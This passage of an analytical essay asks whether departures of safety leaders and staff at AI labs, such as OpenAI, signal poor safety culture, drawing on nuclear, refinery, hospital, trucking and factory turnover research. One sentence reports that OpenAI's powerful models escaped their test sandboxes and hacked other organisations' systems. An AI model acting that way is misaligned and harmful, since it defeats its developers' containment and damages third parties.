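# Can outsiders read an AI lab's safety culture from leadership turnover?

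## What is safety culture, and how much of it can outsiders see?

In July 2026 Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was leaving. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026), the safety teams would report to a new vice president of research and safety, while a separate head of preparedness stayed in the role. Outsiders who cared how safely OpenAI works had to decide what the departure meant.

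The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reports two readings of the reorganization. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that integrating safety work with model development gives it an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. Critics answered that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. The reported facts fit either account. When OpenAI lost safety researchers two years earlier, Fortune (2024) wrote that the departures mattered "because of what they may say about how careful OpenAI is being". Forecasters, regulators and investors can reason in the same way about any AI lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. Whether they should depends partly on what safety culture is.

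### Culture and climate

The phrase "safety culture" entered use in 1986, in the summary report of a review meeting on the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and scholars still disagree on its definition. The *Safety Culture Policy Statement* of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, defines safety culture as the values and behaviour that result when leaders and staff together commit to putting safety ahead of competing goals. It lists nine traits of a good safety culture, such as leaders showing their commitment to safety in their decisions and staff feeling able to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC wants these traits to hold especially when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost.

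For AI labs, safety culture can be defined more simply as the shared beliefs and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. If a lab finishes its safety tests well before the launch date and launches on time, an observer learns little about its culture. It would be more informative to see how the lab decides whether to delay a launch when the tests need another week and a rival has just released a model, but outsiders do not attend the meeting where that decision is made.

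Even people inside an organisation may not be able to describe its culture. *Safety Climate of Small-to-Medium Enterprises* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2018) treats culture as layered. Employees are aware of the outer layer, which consists of their beliefs and their expectations of one another's behaviour, but they are much less aware of the values and assumptions underneath. To study those, researchers have to watch people work and interview them.

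Safety climate is the part of safety culture that a questionnaire can capture, which is what staff say about how safety is treated where they work. Researchers record its level, which is the average answer in a group, and its strength, which is how closely the group's members agree. Washburn, in *Measuring and Promoting Safety Culture*, calls climate a "snapshot" of the more enduring culture at one moment. The distinction matters because most of the statistical evidence on safety culture is evidence about survey answers. Payne and colleagues point out that most studies that claim to measure safety culture used questionnaires and so measured climate.

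### Why culture is hard to see from outside

Nuclear inspectors can see more of an organization's safety culture than most outsiders can. ONR's *Safety Leadership* (2022), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, lists the material they may encounter when they judge a plant's leaders: safety climate surveys, staff engagement surveys, and appraisals of managers by their superiors, peers and subordinates. The regulator especially wants subordinates' views, because they know best how their leader behaves. A forecaster or journalist who follows an AI lab has no right to see any of this material.

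People with inside access can also misjudge how well a company manages safety. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel visited all five of BP's American refineries, interviewed managers and workers, surveyed the workforce and used technical consultants. It concluded that a "substantial gulf" had existed between how well BP managed the risk of major accidents and how well the company believed it did. One reason was that BP combined its safety data as reports moved up the hierarchy, so the head of the refining and marketing business received figures that didn't show results for individual refineries.

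Each of the five refineries also had its own culture. The panel found a very open and trusting environment at Cherry Point but not at Toledo. An AI lab has fewer sites, but the groups that train its models, sell its products and test for dangerous abilities may well have different cultures too. A resignation from one of these groups is primarily evidence about that group, and is evidence about the whole lab only to the extent that the groups are alike.

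The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia defined organisational culture as a force that "persists through reorganizations and the departure of key personnel", in a passage reproduced in AIChE's *Self evaluation tool*. The Baker Panel thought culture could change more than that, and counted changes of leadership among the events that shape a safety culture over time, but it also held that an organisation's culture at any moment reflects earlier periods in its history. Both views give outsiders reason to distinguish the claim that a departure will make the culture worse from the claim that it reveals a culture that was already bad. If culture is as durable as the Columbia board thought, a single departure will seldom change it much, and departures are worth attention mainly for what they reveal.

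### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety managers distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm or failure that has already happened, such as injuries or leaks, from leading indicators, which change before harm occurs. The Baker Panel's example of a leading indicator is the percentage of equipment overdue for inspection, which reflects both the state of the machinery and the quality of oversight. This percentage is only a partial guide, since a pump can fail the day after it passes inspection.

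Lagging indicators are nearly useless for forecasting the worst accidents. Such accidents are rare and often have unrelated causes, so the panel saw limited value in using past ones to predict the next. Their base rate, meaning how often they ordinarily happen, is so low that even a careless operator would usually go years without one, just as a careful operator would. This is why staffing news attracts outsiders. A departure is public and dated, and if it predicts anything, it is a leading indicator that outsiders can observe without waiting for a disaster.

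However, an accurate indicator can still track the wrong hazard, as BP's did. Refining is a high-hazard industry, meaning that an error can kill or injure many people, and it has two kinds of safety to manage. Personal safety concerns slips, falls, vehicle accidents and other mishaps that usually hurt one worker at a time. The protections are fairly simple, such as training, machine guards and protective clothing. Process safety concerns the leaks, over-pressures and corroded pipes that can release dangerous material or energy and kill many people at once. It depends on many controls, both physical, such as alarms and barriers, and human, such as procedures, supervision and operators' experience.

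BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved significantly. Its managers took the improvement as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The panel found that the injury rates "were not predictive" of process safety at the five refineries, and that reliance on them had created false confidence. (It also thought that high turnover among refinery managers had hurt leadership on process safety.)

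An AI lab could make a similar mistake. A chatbot's rude or forbidden answers are frequent and easy to count, and a lab can bring the rate down month by month. But a falling rate of rude answers is little evidence that the lab has prevented rare, large failures, such as a model breaking into another company's computers. Likewise, when someone leaves a lab, an outsider needs to know which hazard that person was working on.

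Payne and colleagues describe safety climate as both a leading and a lagging indicator. Poor climate predicts unsafe events, but climate also deteriorates as accidents accumulate, because employees treat accidents as evidence of how much their employer cares about safety. This reverse causation could also apply to departures, since people may leave because something has already gone wrong.

### Which departures, and out of how many?

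The turnover rate is the number of departures in a period divided by the average headcount. If a lab employs an average of 5,000 people over a year and 500 leave, its turnover rate is 10%. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 are safety staff, meaning employees whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the organisation's work, and 30 of the 500 leavers are from this group. Turnover among safety staff is then 30%. If those 30 had stayed, the lab's overall rate would have been 9.4%, so an outsider who saw only the company-wide figure would barely notice the loss of nearly a third of the safety staff.

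Leadership turnover means departures from posts with authority over the whole organisation or over its safety work. A lab has one head of safety, so if that person leaves, the turnover rate for the post is 100% that year, which sounds dramatic but only means that one person left. It makes more sense to count how many people have held the post over several years and how long each stayed.

Departures can also be voluntary, where the employee chooses to leave, or involuntary, where the employer dismisses the person or abolishes the post. A safety researcher who resigns in protest is judging the lab, whereas a dismissal reflects the lab's judgement of the researcher or the work. Outsiders often struggle to tell the two apart, because a reorganisation can leave someone with a job not worth keeping, and they then resign. Joshua Achiam led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team until the company disbanded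 it in February 2026 and, as The Next Web reported, gave him the title of "chief futurist". By August he had left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). He would appear months later in a count of people who quit the company than in a count of people who gave up a safety post.

### Safety posts and safety lapses

Titles vary between labs and change often, but four kinds of post recur in discussions of departures. The head of safety runs the teams responsible for how released models behave. The Next Web reported that Heidecke's work at OpenAI covered model alignment (getting a model to act as its makers intend), reward systems based on written rules, and evaluations for potentially dangerous capabilities. A head of preparedness concentrates on severe risks; OpenAI hired one in early 2026. Alignment researchers study how to keep more capable future models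 under control, and may have little say over the next product. A board safety committee monitors management. BP had such a committee, made up entirely of outside directors, and management sent it annual safety reports from 1999 to 2005. The Baker Panel still found that the board had not ensured that an effective process safety system was in place.

So outsiders can learn little from the existence of a post, and perhaps no more from a vacancy in it. They would most like to know whether the person in the post could stop a launch, but job titles are a poor guide to that.

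A safety lapse is a documented failure of safety practice, whether or not anyone was harmed. Alongside OpenAI's departures, Axios mentioned that the company's most powerful models had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them, and hacked other organisations' systems. Those events count as lapses. Releasing a model without a test the lab had promised would also count. Resignations and the closure of a safety team do not, however worrying they are. If departures counted as lapses, the claim that departures predict lapses would be true by definition.

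Relying on documented events introduces a bias. Employees under-report unsafe events, and Payne and colleagues cite research that found more under-reporting in organisations with a poorer safety climate. A careless lab may therefore have a cleaner public record than a careful one.

### Two links, two kinds of evidence

Inferring danger from a departure requires two claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that people leave, or leave in a certain way, more often where safety culture is poor. The second is that more goes wrong where safety culture is poor.

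Research on nuclear plants offers a precedent for taking the problem apart like this, and shows why a plausible framework needs testing. *Organization and Safety in Nuclear Power Plants*, a 1990 study for the NRC by Marcus, Nichols and colleagues, proposed that features of management affect four intermediate outcomes (efficiency, compliance, quality and innovation), which in turn affect safety. When the study tested part of this scheme, the hours a reactor spent running and its rate of outages were unrelated to the five safety indicators, although it had seemed reasonable to expect an efficiently run plant to be a safe one. A utility's finances and its record of learning from reported problems did have significant effects once the analysis allowed for delays.

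How much a departure reveals about a lab's safety culture depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If 30% of labs with a poor safety culture lost their head of safety in a given year, and 20% of labs with a good one did, the ratio would be 1.5, and news of a departure should change an outsider's view only a little. An account from the person who left can be stronger evidence than the departure alone. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI safety team, wrote when he resigned in 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". That is direct testimony from someone in a position to observe the culture, but it doesn't show whether any lapse followed.

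The link from safety culture to lapses looks firmer, at least outside AI. Payne and colleagues call safety climate a robust predictor of workplace safety and of how safely employees behave. But Texas City is a reason to ask which kind of safety the studies measured. "Workplace safety" seems to mean something closer to injuries on the job than to the rare, large failures people worry about with AI.

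Departures can be only weakly correlated with lapses even if both are moderately correlated with poor culture. Suppose both correlations with poor culture are 0.4, and departures are related to lapses only through culture. In a simple linear model, the correlation between departures and lapses is then 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, and departures account for less than 3% of the variation in lapses.

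## Why might departures and poor safety go together?

The figure of 0.16 rests on the assumption that poor culture is the only thing connecting departures with lapses, but there are five other possible connections. A departure can itself cause harm by taking knowledge out of the lab. People can leave because they object to how the lab treats safety. Fast growth or commercial pressure can produce both departures and lapses. A lapse can lead to people losing their jobs. And a departure can make a lab safer if the person who left was part of the problem. Events happen in a different order in each case, so knowing when someone left can help outsiders tell the cases apart. They can often find out when someone left even if they can't find out why.

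### Lost knowledge

When the engineer who built a lab's test for dangerous biological knowledge leaves, the lab may lose knowledge it needs to use the test properly, because documentation seldom covers everything. For example, the remaining staff may not know that the test gives misleadingly low scores when a model refuses to answer, so they may pass a model that should have failed. The departure also weakens the rest of the team, who have to take on the engineer's work and, once a successor arrives, learn how far to trust that person's judgement.

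New staff are themselves a safety risk. Huizinga, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Association between Occupational Injury and Subsequent Employment Termination*, followed new hires at an appliance factory in the American Midwest. In their first 60 days, workers made first visits to the factory clinic for work injuries at a rate of 71 per 100 person-years (100 people working for a year), compared with 46 over the whole study. This fits decades of research on job tenure and injury, but that research is about workers who get hurt themselves. A new safety researcher's mistake would more likely harm someone else, and it might take months to discover.

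If departures harm safety because knowledge is lost, lapses should come after departures, and the risk should be highest while the post is empty or the successor is still learning. The leaver's motive should make no difference, because an engineer who retires takes as much knowledge as one who resigns in disgust. A good test would be to look only at departures unrelated to safety concerns, such as retirement or illness, and see whether lapses still follow.

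### Leaving in protest

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of how people respond to a declining organisation. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to put things right, which he called voice. Loyal members are slower to leave and more inclined to use voice.

The staff at an AI lab who care most about safety are likely to be the first to notice when it slips, and the first to leave if their complaints get nowhere. Their departures are then a symptom of declining safety, and a lapse may come later or not at all. An outsider would expect the leavers to come mainly from safety teams, and perhaps to go in a cluster after a particular decision, such as a rushed launch. A resignation on its own is only a sign that something may be wrong, but published reasons, like those Jan Leike gave when he resigned in 2024, can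 explain what.

Hirschman also argued that exit can weaken voice. His example was a publicly funded school whose quality declines. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people who could have said exactly what was wrong. Since its funding doesn't depend on them, it has little reason to improve. Hirschman observed that Latin American rulers had long removed critics by encouraging them to go into exile. A manager who is tired of objections to launches may be similarly relieved when the objectors resign. In that case, departures caused by poor safety also make it worse.

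Departures don't always weaken dissent among those who stay. Hirschman had earlier seen emigration and public protest mainly as alternatives, but his study of East Germany in 1989 described how they worked together to bring down the communist regime (Hirschman, 1993). A prominent resignation might likewise embolden the people who stay.

There is less evidence than one might expect that danger generally drives staff away. In *Workplace injury rates and firm-level turnover in Montana's oil and gas industry*, Bradley, Brennan and Wagner (2019) studied 296 employers from 2010 to 2015, during a fracking boom. They chose this setting because labour was scarce and workers could easily move to an employer they preferred. Even so, they found no significant relationship between an employer's injury rate and the share of its workers who left in the same quarter. One possible reason they mention is that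 wages can compensate for risk.

Safety researchers could be either more or less likely than oil workers to quit over poor safety. They chose a job preventing harm, so they may be quicker to resign over carelessness. But an oil worker who quits a dangerous site escapes the danger, while a researcher who believes a lab endangers everyone would still be in danger after resigning, and may reasonably decide to stay and argue.

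### A shared cause

Growth can also mislead an observer, as the Montana data show. When Bradley and colleagues counted new hires together with departures, they estimated that a doubling of an employer's injury rate went with a 26% rise in the combined measure. Departures alone showed no such relationship, so they suggest that the hires explain it, because new workers are more likely to get hurt. The firms with more injuries may simply have been hiring many new workers, but someone who saw only that "turnover" and injuries went up together might have thought that workers were leaving because the firms were unsafe.

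Bradley and colleagues used fixed effects, a method that compares each employer with itself over time. This removes lasting differences between employers, such as one firm having been badly run throughout, but not changes within a firm from one quarter to the next, such as a sudden rush of orders. The researchers adjusted for oil and gas prices and for unemployment, but they probably couldn't account for every pressure on a company.

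Commercial pressure may also contribute to both. Researchers writing in Claims Journal (2026) name finances, regulatory enforcement and corporate governance as key drivers of workplace safety, and any of these could also affect who stays. *Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm Performance, and CEO Turnover* found that chief executives were more likely to be forced out after large tariff cuts, which expose companies to more competition. If the same competition led companies to skimp on safety, CEO dismissals and accidents would go together without either causing the other.

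Competitive pressure could cause both departures and safety lapses at an AI lab. For example, a rival might release a better model, and the lab might then shorten its tests, reorganise its teams and lose some staff to the rival. Either the departures or any lapses could come first. An outsider who already knows about the pressure should learn little from the departures, and the rivalry between AI labs is well known. If engineers and sales staff are leaving as fast as safety staff, the cause probably isn't specific to safety.

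### When accidents cause departures

The evidence that accidents make people leave is more direct. To measure this, Huizinga and colleagues linked personnel records for 3,752 hourly factory workers, hired between 2012 and 2016, to the factory clinic's records. Within 60 days of starting, 1,172 had left, 793 of them involuntarily, 345 voluntarily, and the rest for other or unclear reasons. The researchers counted only the days after a worker's clinic visit as time following an injury, so an injury could explain a departure only if it came first.

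After adjustment for sex, ethnicity, shift and type of work, the hazard ratio was 2.58 (95% confidence interval 2.12 to 3.15), meaning that on any given day an injured worker was about two and a half times as likely to leave as an uninjured one. This estimate may be too low if some workers left without reporting an injury, or too high if some delayed going to the clinic with a strained back.

The ratio was 2.74 for involuntary departures and 2.29 for voluntary ones, a gap that could easily be chance. It is also unclear how many of the voluntary departures were really voluntary. Of the 345 people in that group, 216 had failed to turn up for three days without explanation. The researchers counted this as a choice to leave, but opinions differed when they discussed it with the employer. Even people with full access to personnel files can disagree about whether someone quit, so journalists should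 be cautious about judging this from a farewell post.

The pattern also appears among more experienced workers. Huizinga and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study by Okechukwu and colleagues of 1,331 nursing home workers, who had an average of 6.3 years' experience when they enrolled. Injury in that study was also associated with later voluntary and involuntary job loss, and more strongly with involuntary loss.

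Both studies concern the injured person, though, and an outsider would like to know whether coworkers leave as well. In Montana, the share of an employer's workers who left was 3.3 percentage points higher in quarters with a severe injury. At an average employer, with 26 workers, that is less than one extra departure. Bradley and colleagues think the person who left was probably the injured worker rather than an alarmed coworker.

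Larger accidents may lead more staff to leave. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Time to take corporate innovation initiatives*, examined 120 accidents that listed Chinese manufacturers reported between 2009 and 2016. Staff turnover was higher after bigger accidents and after those caused by employee error. Corporate social responsibility work weakened both effects, while research and development spending strengthened the effect of accident size. AI labs spend heavily on research, but factory accidents with casualties are so unlike most AI incidents that it would be rash to assume this last result applies to AI labs.

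Leaders often leave because someone has to take the blame. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *New research says CEOs have a vital — but indirect — influence*, BP ousted its chief executive, Tony Hayward, a few months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in April 2010. Paik, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *CEO turnover after product-harm crises*, found that American companies were more likely to replace their CEOs after product recalls, especially when the recalls were proactive and offered extensive remedies. So a CEO may be more likely to be replaced when the company has responded to a hazard fairly well, and an outsider who took the change as a sign of carelessness would be penalizing the company for acting.

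Environmental penalties have a similar effect. Ugur Lel, a finance professor at the University of Georgia, found that boards were 21.8% more likely to fire their CEO in the year after a civil or criminal penalty from the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to Terry College of Business' *Toxic CEOs*. If this is a relative increase, and boards ordinarily fired 5 CEOs in 100 each year, they would fire about 6 in 100 after a penalty. The great majority would keep their jobs, so a CEO's survival would not prove to an outsider that the company had a clean record. Lel also notes that most of the environmental damage is done by the time the agency acts.

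Under this route, the lapse comes first, but outsiders may hear about the departure first. Suppose a lab discovers a serious lapse in March, dismisses the person responsible in April and discloses the lapse in June. The departure would have helped a forecaster who follows the news to predict the June disclosure, but it is no evidence of whether the lab is more likely to fail again. Anyone testing whether lapses follow departures should therefore date each lapse by when it happened, not when the public found out.

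### When a departure is good news

Some leaders are bad for safety, and replacing them could help. The researchers in Claims Journal cite earlier work suggesting that overconfident chief executives, and pay in company shares, can undermine workplace safety. Evidence that replacing a leader improves safety is harder to find. The tariff study found that companies that forced out their CEOs then performed better than similar companies that kept theirs. But it measured business performance, which a company can sometimes improve by cutting safety work. Boards also tend to dismiss leaders after an unusually bad run, when performance often recovers even without a new leader. Comparing similar companies reduces that problem but may not remove it.

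Even when a new leader improves safety, the public record may look worse for a while. Mayo, Ball and Mills (2022), in *CEO Tenure and Recall Risk Management in the Consumer Products Industry*, studied 125 listed companies that had 307 new CEOs and issued 584 voluntary recalls between 1992 and 2016. Recalls were 77% higher in roughly the first three years of a CEO's tenure than later, according to *Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls* (2021), a summary from Indiana University. Ball attributes this to new CEOs being able to blame their predecessors, whereas longer-serving CEOs would have to take the blame themselves. The effect was stronger when the predecessor had left under poor circumstances. Mayo said that the data could not show whether any of this was conscious.

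It seems unlikely that products became more dangerous when a new boss arrived. A new head of safety at an AI lab could also find and publish problems that the previous one left alone, and an outsider who counted published lapses would wrongly conclude that the change had done harm. The number of recorded problems depends partly on how hard people look. At the appliance factory, researchers in a separate study questioned workers every week and found 58 new cases of hand or arm symptoms per 100 person-years, while the clinic's records showed only 8.5 sprains and strains of the wrist or hand.

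### When nobody leaves

Low turnover can accompany poor safety too, most obviously because staff can lose money by leaving. Technology companies, including AI labs, often pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become fully theirs, only after they have stayed for a set time. Someone who would lose a large sum by resigning in May might wait until December. Bradley and colleagues cite research on the transport industry in which rewards for faster delivery weakened the link between workplace hazards and workers' intentions to leave. Shares in a lab could likewise encourage speed and make staff less likely to leave over safety, if a quick launch raises the shares' value and staff must stay to collect it.

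Loyalty is harder to interpret because, although Hirschman expected loyal members to speak up, they may keep quiet when managers treat complaints as disloyal, as sometimes happens. Other employees keep quiet because they fear retaliation, or don't leave because they doubt they could find another job. In Montana fewer workers left when unemployment was higher, but that doesn't show that the oil fields had become safer.

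Low turnover may also mean that the critics have already left. Suppose eight people on a safety team of 20 think the lab is reckless. All eight resign in one year, which puts turnover at 40%, and the lab replaces them with people who don't share that view. The next year one person leaves and turnover falls to 5%, but the lab is no safer and has fewer people who would object. Low turnover is therefore more reassuring when there are also signs that staff raise concerns and sometimes change the lab's decisions.

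### Telling the routes apart

Departures can signal danger because the lab is losing knowledge or because staff are leaving in protest, but retaining staff by itself fixes only the first problem. If a rival is luring away the engineer who understands the tests, matching the offer keeps the tests working. If the engineer is leaving because managers ignore the results, a large enough bonus may prevent the resignation, but managers will still ignore the results and outsiders will lose a warning. Keeping the engineer in that case helps only if they continue to criticise and someone listens.

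Several routes can be at work in the same episode. For example, a lapse might lead to a dismissal, colleagues might resign over how the lab handled it, and the lab might then lose knowledge it needed to prevent the next lapse. The table shows the pattern each route would produce by itself.

| Route | Order of events | What an outsider would observe | What the departure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
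| Lost knowledge | Departure, then lapses while the post is empty or the successor is new | Lapses in the leaver's area of work, even after retirements | Risk has gone up, and retention would have helped |
| Protest | Safety worsens, then people leave; a lapse may follow | Mostly safety staff leaving, often close together, some with public reasons | Safety was already poor, and retention alone would hide it |
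| Shared cause | Growth or pressure, then departures and lapses in either order | Heavy hiring or reorganisation, with departures across many departments | Little, if the pressure is already known |
| Accidents cause departures | Lapse, then departure, though news may reverse the order | Dismissals, or exits of people close to the failure | A lapse may already have happened |
| Repair | Poor safety, then a new leader, then improvement | More disclosures at first, then fewer lapses | Risk may be falling |

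## Does losing ordinary staff come before accidents?

A single AI lab has too few departures and too few known lapses to show whether losing staff leads to harm. Hospitals, trucking companies and factories have plenty of both, and researchers have matched their staff records with deaths, crashes and broken products.

### Nurses and doctors in English hospitals

In *Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts* (2024), Moscelli, Mello and colleagues used monthly payroll records from England's National Health Service (NHS) to track nurses and doctors leaving 148 acute trusts, the bodies that run general hospitals, from April 2010 to March 2019. They compared turnover in each month with deaths within 30 days of admission among patients admitted the next month. They adjusted for patients' age, sex and other illnesses, and for the number of nurses and senior doctors, so that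 the results would reflect people leaving and not simply a shortage of staff.

The study used fixed effects to compare each trust only with itself within the same financial year, so a deficit that lasted the whole year could not explain the result.

In an average month, 2.35% of a trust's nurses left. A rise of one standard deviation in that rate, a fairly ordinary change equal to about 20 more nurses leaving, was associated with 35 extra deaths within 30 days per 100,000 admissions (95% confidence interval 24 to 45), on top of the usual 2,690. For senior doctors, a rise of one standard deviation equalled about seven more leaving and was associated with 14 extra deaths per 100,000 (5 to 24).

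In relative terms, deaths rose by 1.3% with nurse turnover and by 0.5% with doctor turnover. The article also gives figures of 8.89% and 3.56%, but these come from misreading 239 extra deaths a month nationwide as 239 deaths per 100,000 admissions.

Nobody could detect an effect this small by watching a single hospital. An average trust admits about 4,600 patients a month, of whom about 124 die within 30 days. If 20 more nurses left, the expected number of deaths would rise to about 126, but chance alone often moves the figure up or down by 10 or so. After Moscelli and colleagues removed differences between trusts, years and seasons, the correlation between nurse turnover and mortality was 0.063, so turnover accounted for about 0.4% of the remaining variation in deaths.

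Among planned admissions, neither nurse nor doctor turnover was significantly linked to deaths. The estimates were four extra deaths per 100,000 for nurse turnover and two fewer for doctor turnover, and both could easily be chance. Emergency readmissions after planned treatment showed no clear change either. Moscelli and colleagues think the effect appears among emergency patients because they are more likely to die (4.09% do, against 0.47% of planned patients). This is plausible, but the low death rate among planned patients also makes the null result weak evidence that turnover doesn't affect them. If nurse turnover raised their deaths by the same 1.3%, there would be only six more per 100,000, too few for the study to distinguish from none.

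The link was about as strong when the researchers averaged turnover over the previous six months and nearly twice as strong over nine, but it had faded at 12. Deaths rose both when nurses moved to another NHS hospital and when they left NHS hospitals altogether, for example to retire. This is more consistent with hospitals losing knowledge than with nurses leaving in protest. For senior doctors, the link was significant only in trusts where few of them usually left, perhaps because those trusts were less used to coping with departures.

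Moscelli and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. A flu outbreak at one trust from January to March, for example, could exhaust the staff, so that more of them resign in February, and also kill more patients in March. Controls for the season would not account for an outbreak that was worse in one place than elsewhere.

It is also hard to explain why the researchers found lower mortality when turnover among senior trainees was higher. They suggest that trusts with many trainees tend to have better facilities, but comparing each trust with itself should already have removed that difference. Trainees change hospitals on a fixed timetable, so the time of year may be the reason. If so, the seasonal controls were imperfect, and the results for nurses and senior doctors might be slightly wrong too.

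### Truck drivers and trucking companies

Turnover is far higher in American trucking, where some companies lose more drivers in a year than they employ at any one time. *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Retention and Safety*, a report by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA, 2003), covered 25,609 drivers whose first and last roadside inspections were at least two years apart. The researchers counted how many different employers each driver had across their inspections. Compared with drivers who had fewer employers, those with six or more had 1.6 times the odds of having crashed and 2.2 times the odds of having crashed more than once.

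The odds of a crash began to rise when drivers had more than two jobs a year. According to FMCSA's summary, the odds of several crashes more than double for drivers with three or more jobs a year. But the researchers considered their tests at that level unreliable because so few drivers changed jobs that often.

The main weakness is that the study counted jobs and crashes over the same period, so a driver who crashed, lost the job and found another would look the same as one who changed jobs and then crashed. The researchers also missed many short jobs because each driver was inspected only about 2.7 times a year. And people who drive more miles have more chances both to crash and to be inspected while working for a new company, but the odds ratios aren't adjusted for mileage.

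In *Examining the Relationship Between CMV Driver Retention and Safety*, Virginia Tech researchers used data on about 21,000 drivers at one large company to try to separate voluntary from involuntary departures. Drivers who stayed throughout were significantly less likely than those who left to have a later traffic violation or a later crash serious enough to report. Among those who left, drivers without a recent crash were significantly less likely to be in an injury crash than those who left soon after one. A recent crash doesn't prove that a driver was dismissed, but it is presumably a common reason for dismissal.

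Both studies are about individual drivers, but an outsider usually wants to know about a company. If a company dismisses its worst drivers, its turnover rises and its remaining drivers are safer, while the dismissed drivers go on to crash elsewhere. Data on individuals would correctly show that leavers are dangerous, but an outsider might wrongly conclude that the company they left is dangerous too.

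Few studies have examined turnover and safety across whole companies. A 2013 meta-analysis of turnover and company performance had to leave safety out for this reason, according to *How Does Driver Turnover Affect Motor Carrier Safety Performance* (Miller, Saldanha and colleagues, 2017). The 2017 paper also cites a 1988 study by Corsi and Fanara, which found that accident rates rose linearly with turnover. Later studies found that the increase levelled off as turnover rose.

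Miller and colleagues used data on companies over time to compare several curves relating turnover to safety. They found that safety keeps getting worse as turnover rises, but by less and less. A rise from 10% to 30% a year should therefore do more harm than a rise from 110% to 130%. Some earlier researchers had fitted a quadratic curve, which can make the companies with the highest turnover look safer than those in the middle. The pattern Miller and colleagues found resembles the English result for senior doctors. It also suggests that a few departures from a team that people rarely leave may matter more than the same number from a team with constant turnover.

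Miller and colleagues also found that turnover did less harm at companies whose managers set formal rules and procedures and made decisions centrally, at least for the aspects of safety that drivers control most. They argue that these companies keep knowledge in their routines, so less of it is lost when a driver leaves. But companies with strict rules may also be more careful in other ways.

### The July changeover

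In all these studies, turnover could be a symptom of some other problem. American teaching hospitals offer a better test, because many of their doctors leave at the same time each year, however well or badly the hospital is doing. Around 1 July, the most senior residents (doctors in specialist training) finish, new medical graduates arrive, and everyone in between moves up a level.

Huckman and Barro (2005), in *Cohort Turnover and Productivity*, studied roughly 700 hospitals a year between 1993 and 2001. They compared the change in mortality from April–May to July–August at teaching hospitals with the change at non-teaching hospitals, which have the same seasons but no changeover of residents. Major teaching hospitals, those with at least one resident for every four beds, had a relative increase of 0.122 percentage points, or 4.3% of their average mortality. Their patients also stayed 1.9%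 longer. Minor teaching hospitals had slightly longer stays but no significant rise in deaths.

If the effect is real, it means that roughly 1,500 to 2,750 deaths a year came earlier than they otherwise would have, according to *New Hospital Residents and Increased Mortality* (2005), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Huckman and Barro checked whether healthier patients were avoiding teaching hospitals in July, which would have left the sicker ones behind. This seems unlikely, because admissions at major teaching hospitals rose relative to other hospitals.

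The hospitals that relied most on residents had no significant rise in deaths, though they might have been expected to suffer most. Huckman and Barro found preliminary signs that these hospitals supervised their new residents more closely. If that is right, an organisation can lose many experienced people at once and still protect its patients.

Performance at major teaching hospitals began to decline several months *before* the changeover, according to the abstract of a later version of the paper, quoted by Roberto (2014) in *Employee Turnover*. The researchers suggest that hospitals start handing over responsibilities early. That may be right, since people often stop doing a job before they formally leave it. But major teaching hospitals could also have a different seasonal pattern for some reason unrelated to turnover, which would make the comparison with other hospitals less trustworthy.

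Other researchers disagree about whether the July effect exists. Young and colleagues' *July Effect* (2011) reviewed 39 studies and found that the larger and better-designed ones more often showed higher mortality. Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues' *Reassessing the July Effect* later reviewed 113 studies, of which 92 reported no effect of any kind. In its pooled mortality results, the odds of death early in the training year were 1.01 times the odds later on (0.98 to 1.05).

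A small study of one speciality would usually miss a 4% rise in deaths, so the count of 92 is weaker evidence than it seems. The pooled estimate is better evidence and is close to no effect, but its upper limit is about equal to Huckman and Barro's estimate. When Zogg and colleagues removed the weakest studies, the range widened to 0.96 to 1.08, which easily includes that estimate. The changeover probably causes either a small rise in deaths or none.

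The evidence for a loss of efficiency is better. In *July effect in hospitalized cirrhosis patients*, Celdir, Wehby and colleagues (2025) compared teaching with non-teaching hospitals in May and July, using about 102,000 hospital stays by people with severe liver scarring. They found no difference in deaths (odds ratio 1.01, 0.88 to 1.16), but relative to non-teaching hospitals, stays at teaching hospitals were 3% longer in July, and 19% longer for patients with severe complications. They advise caution about this result because stays hardly changed at teaching hospitals but got shorter at the others.

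*Impact of Resident Rotations on Critically Ill Patient Outcomes* reports no overall rise in intensive care deaths in France, where trainees rotate twice a year, but it does report a rise among less severely ill patients. Perhaps senior doctors watch the sickest patients so closely that a trainee's inexperience matters less, though this is only a guess.

Hospitals also know when the changeover is coming, and the senior doctors and nurses who supervise the new residents stay on. An AI lab that loses several experienced people to a rival in one month may have neither advantage, so the July studies should not reassure it much.

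### Payday at a phone factory

The best evidence that turnover itself does harm comes from a factory in China. In *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover*, Moon, Loyalka and colleagues (2020) studied 44 assembly lines making a premium mobile device between September 2014 and June 2015. Workers tended to wait for their monthly pay and then quit. On average, 2.9% of a line's workers left in the week before payday week and 9.3% in the week after it.

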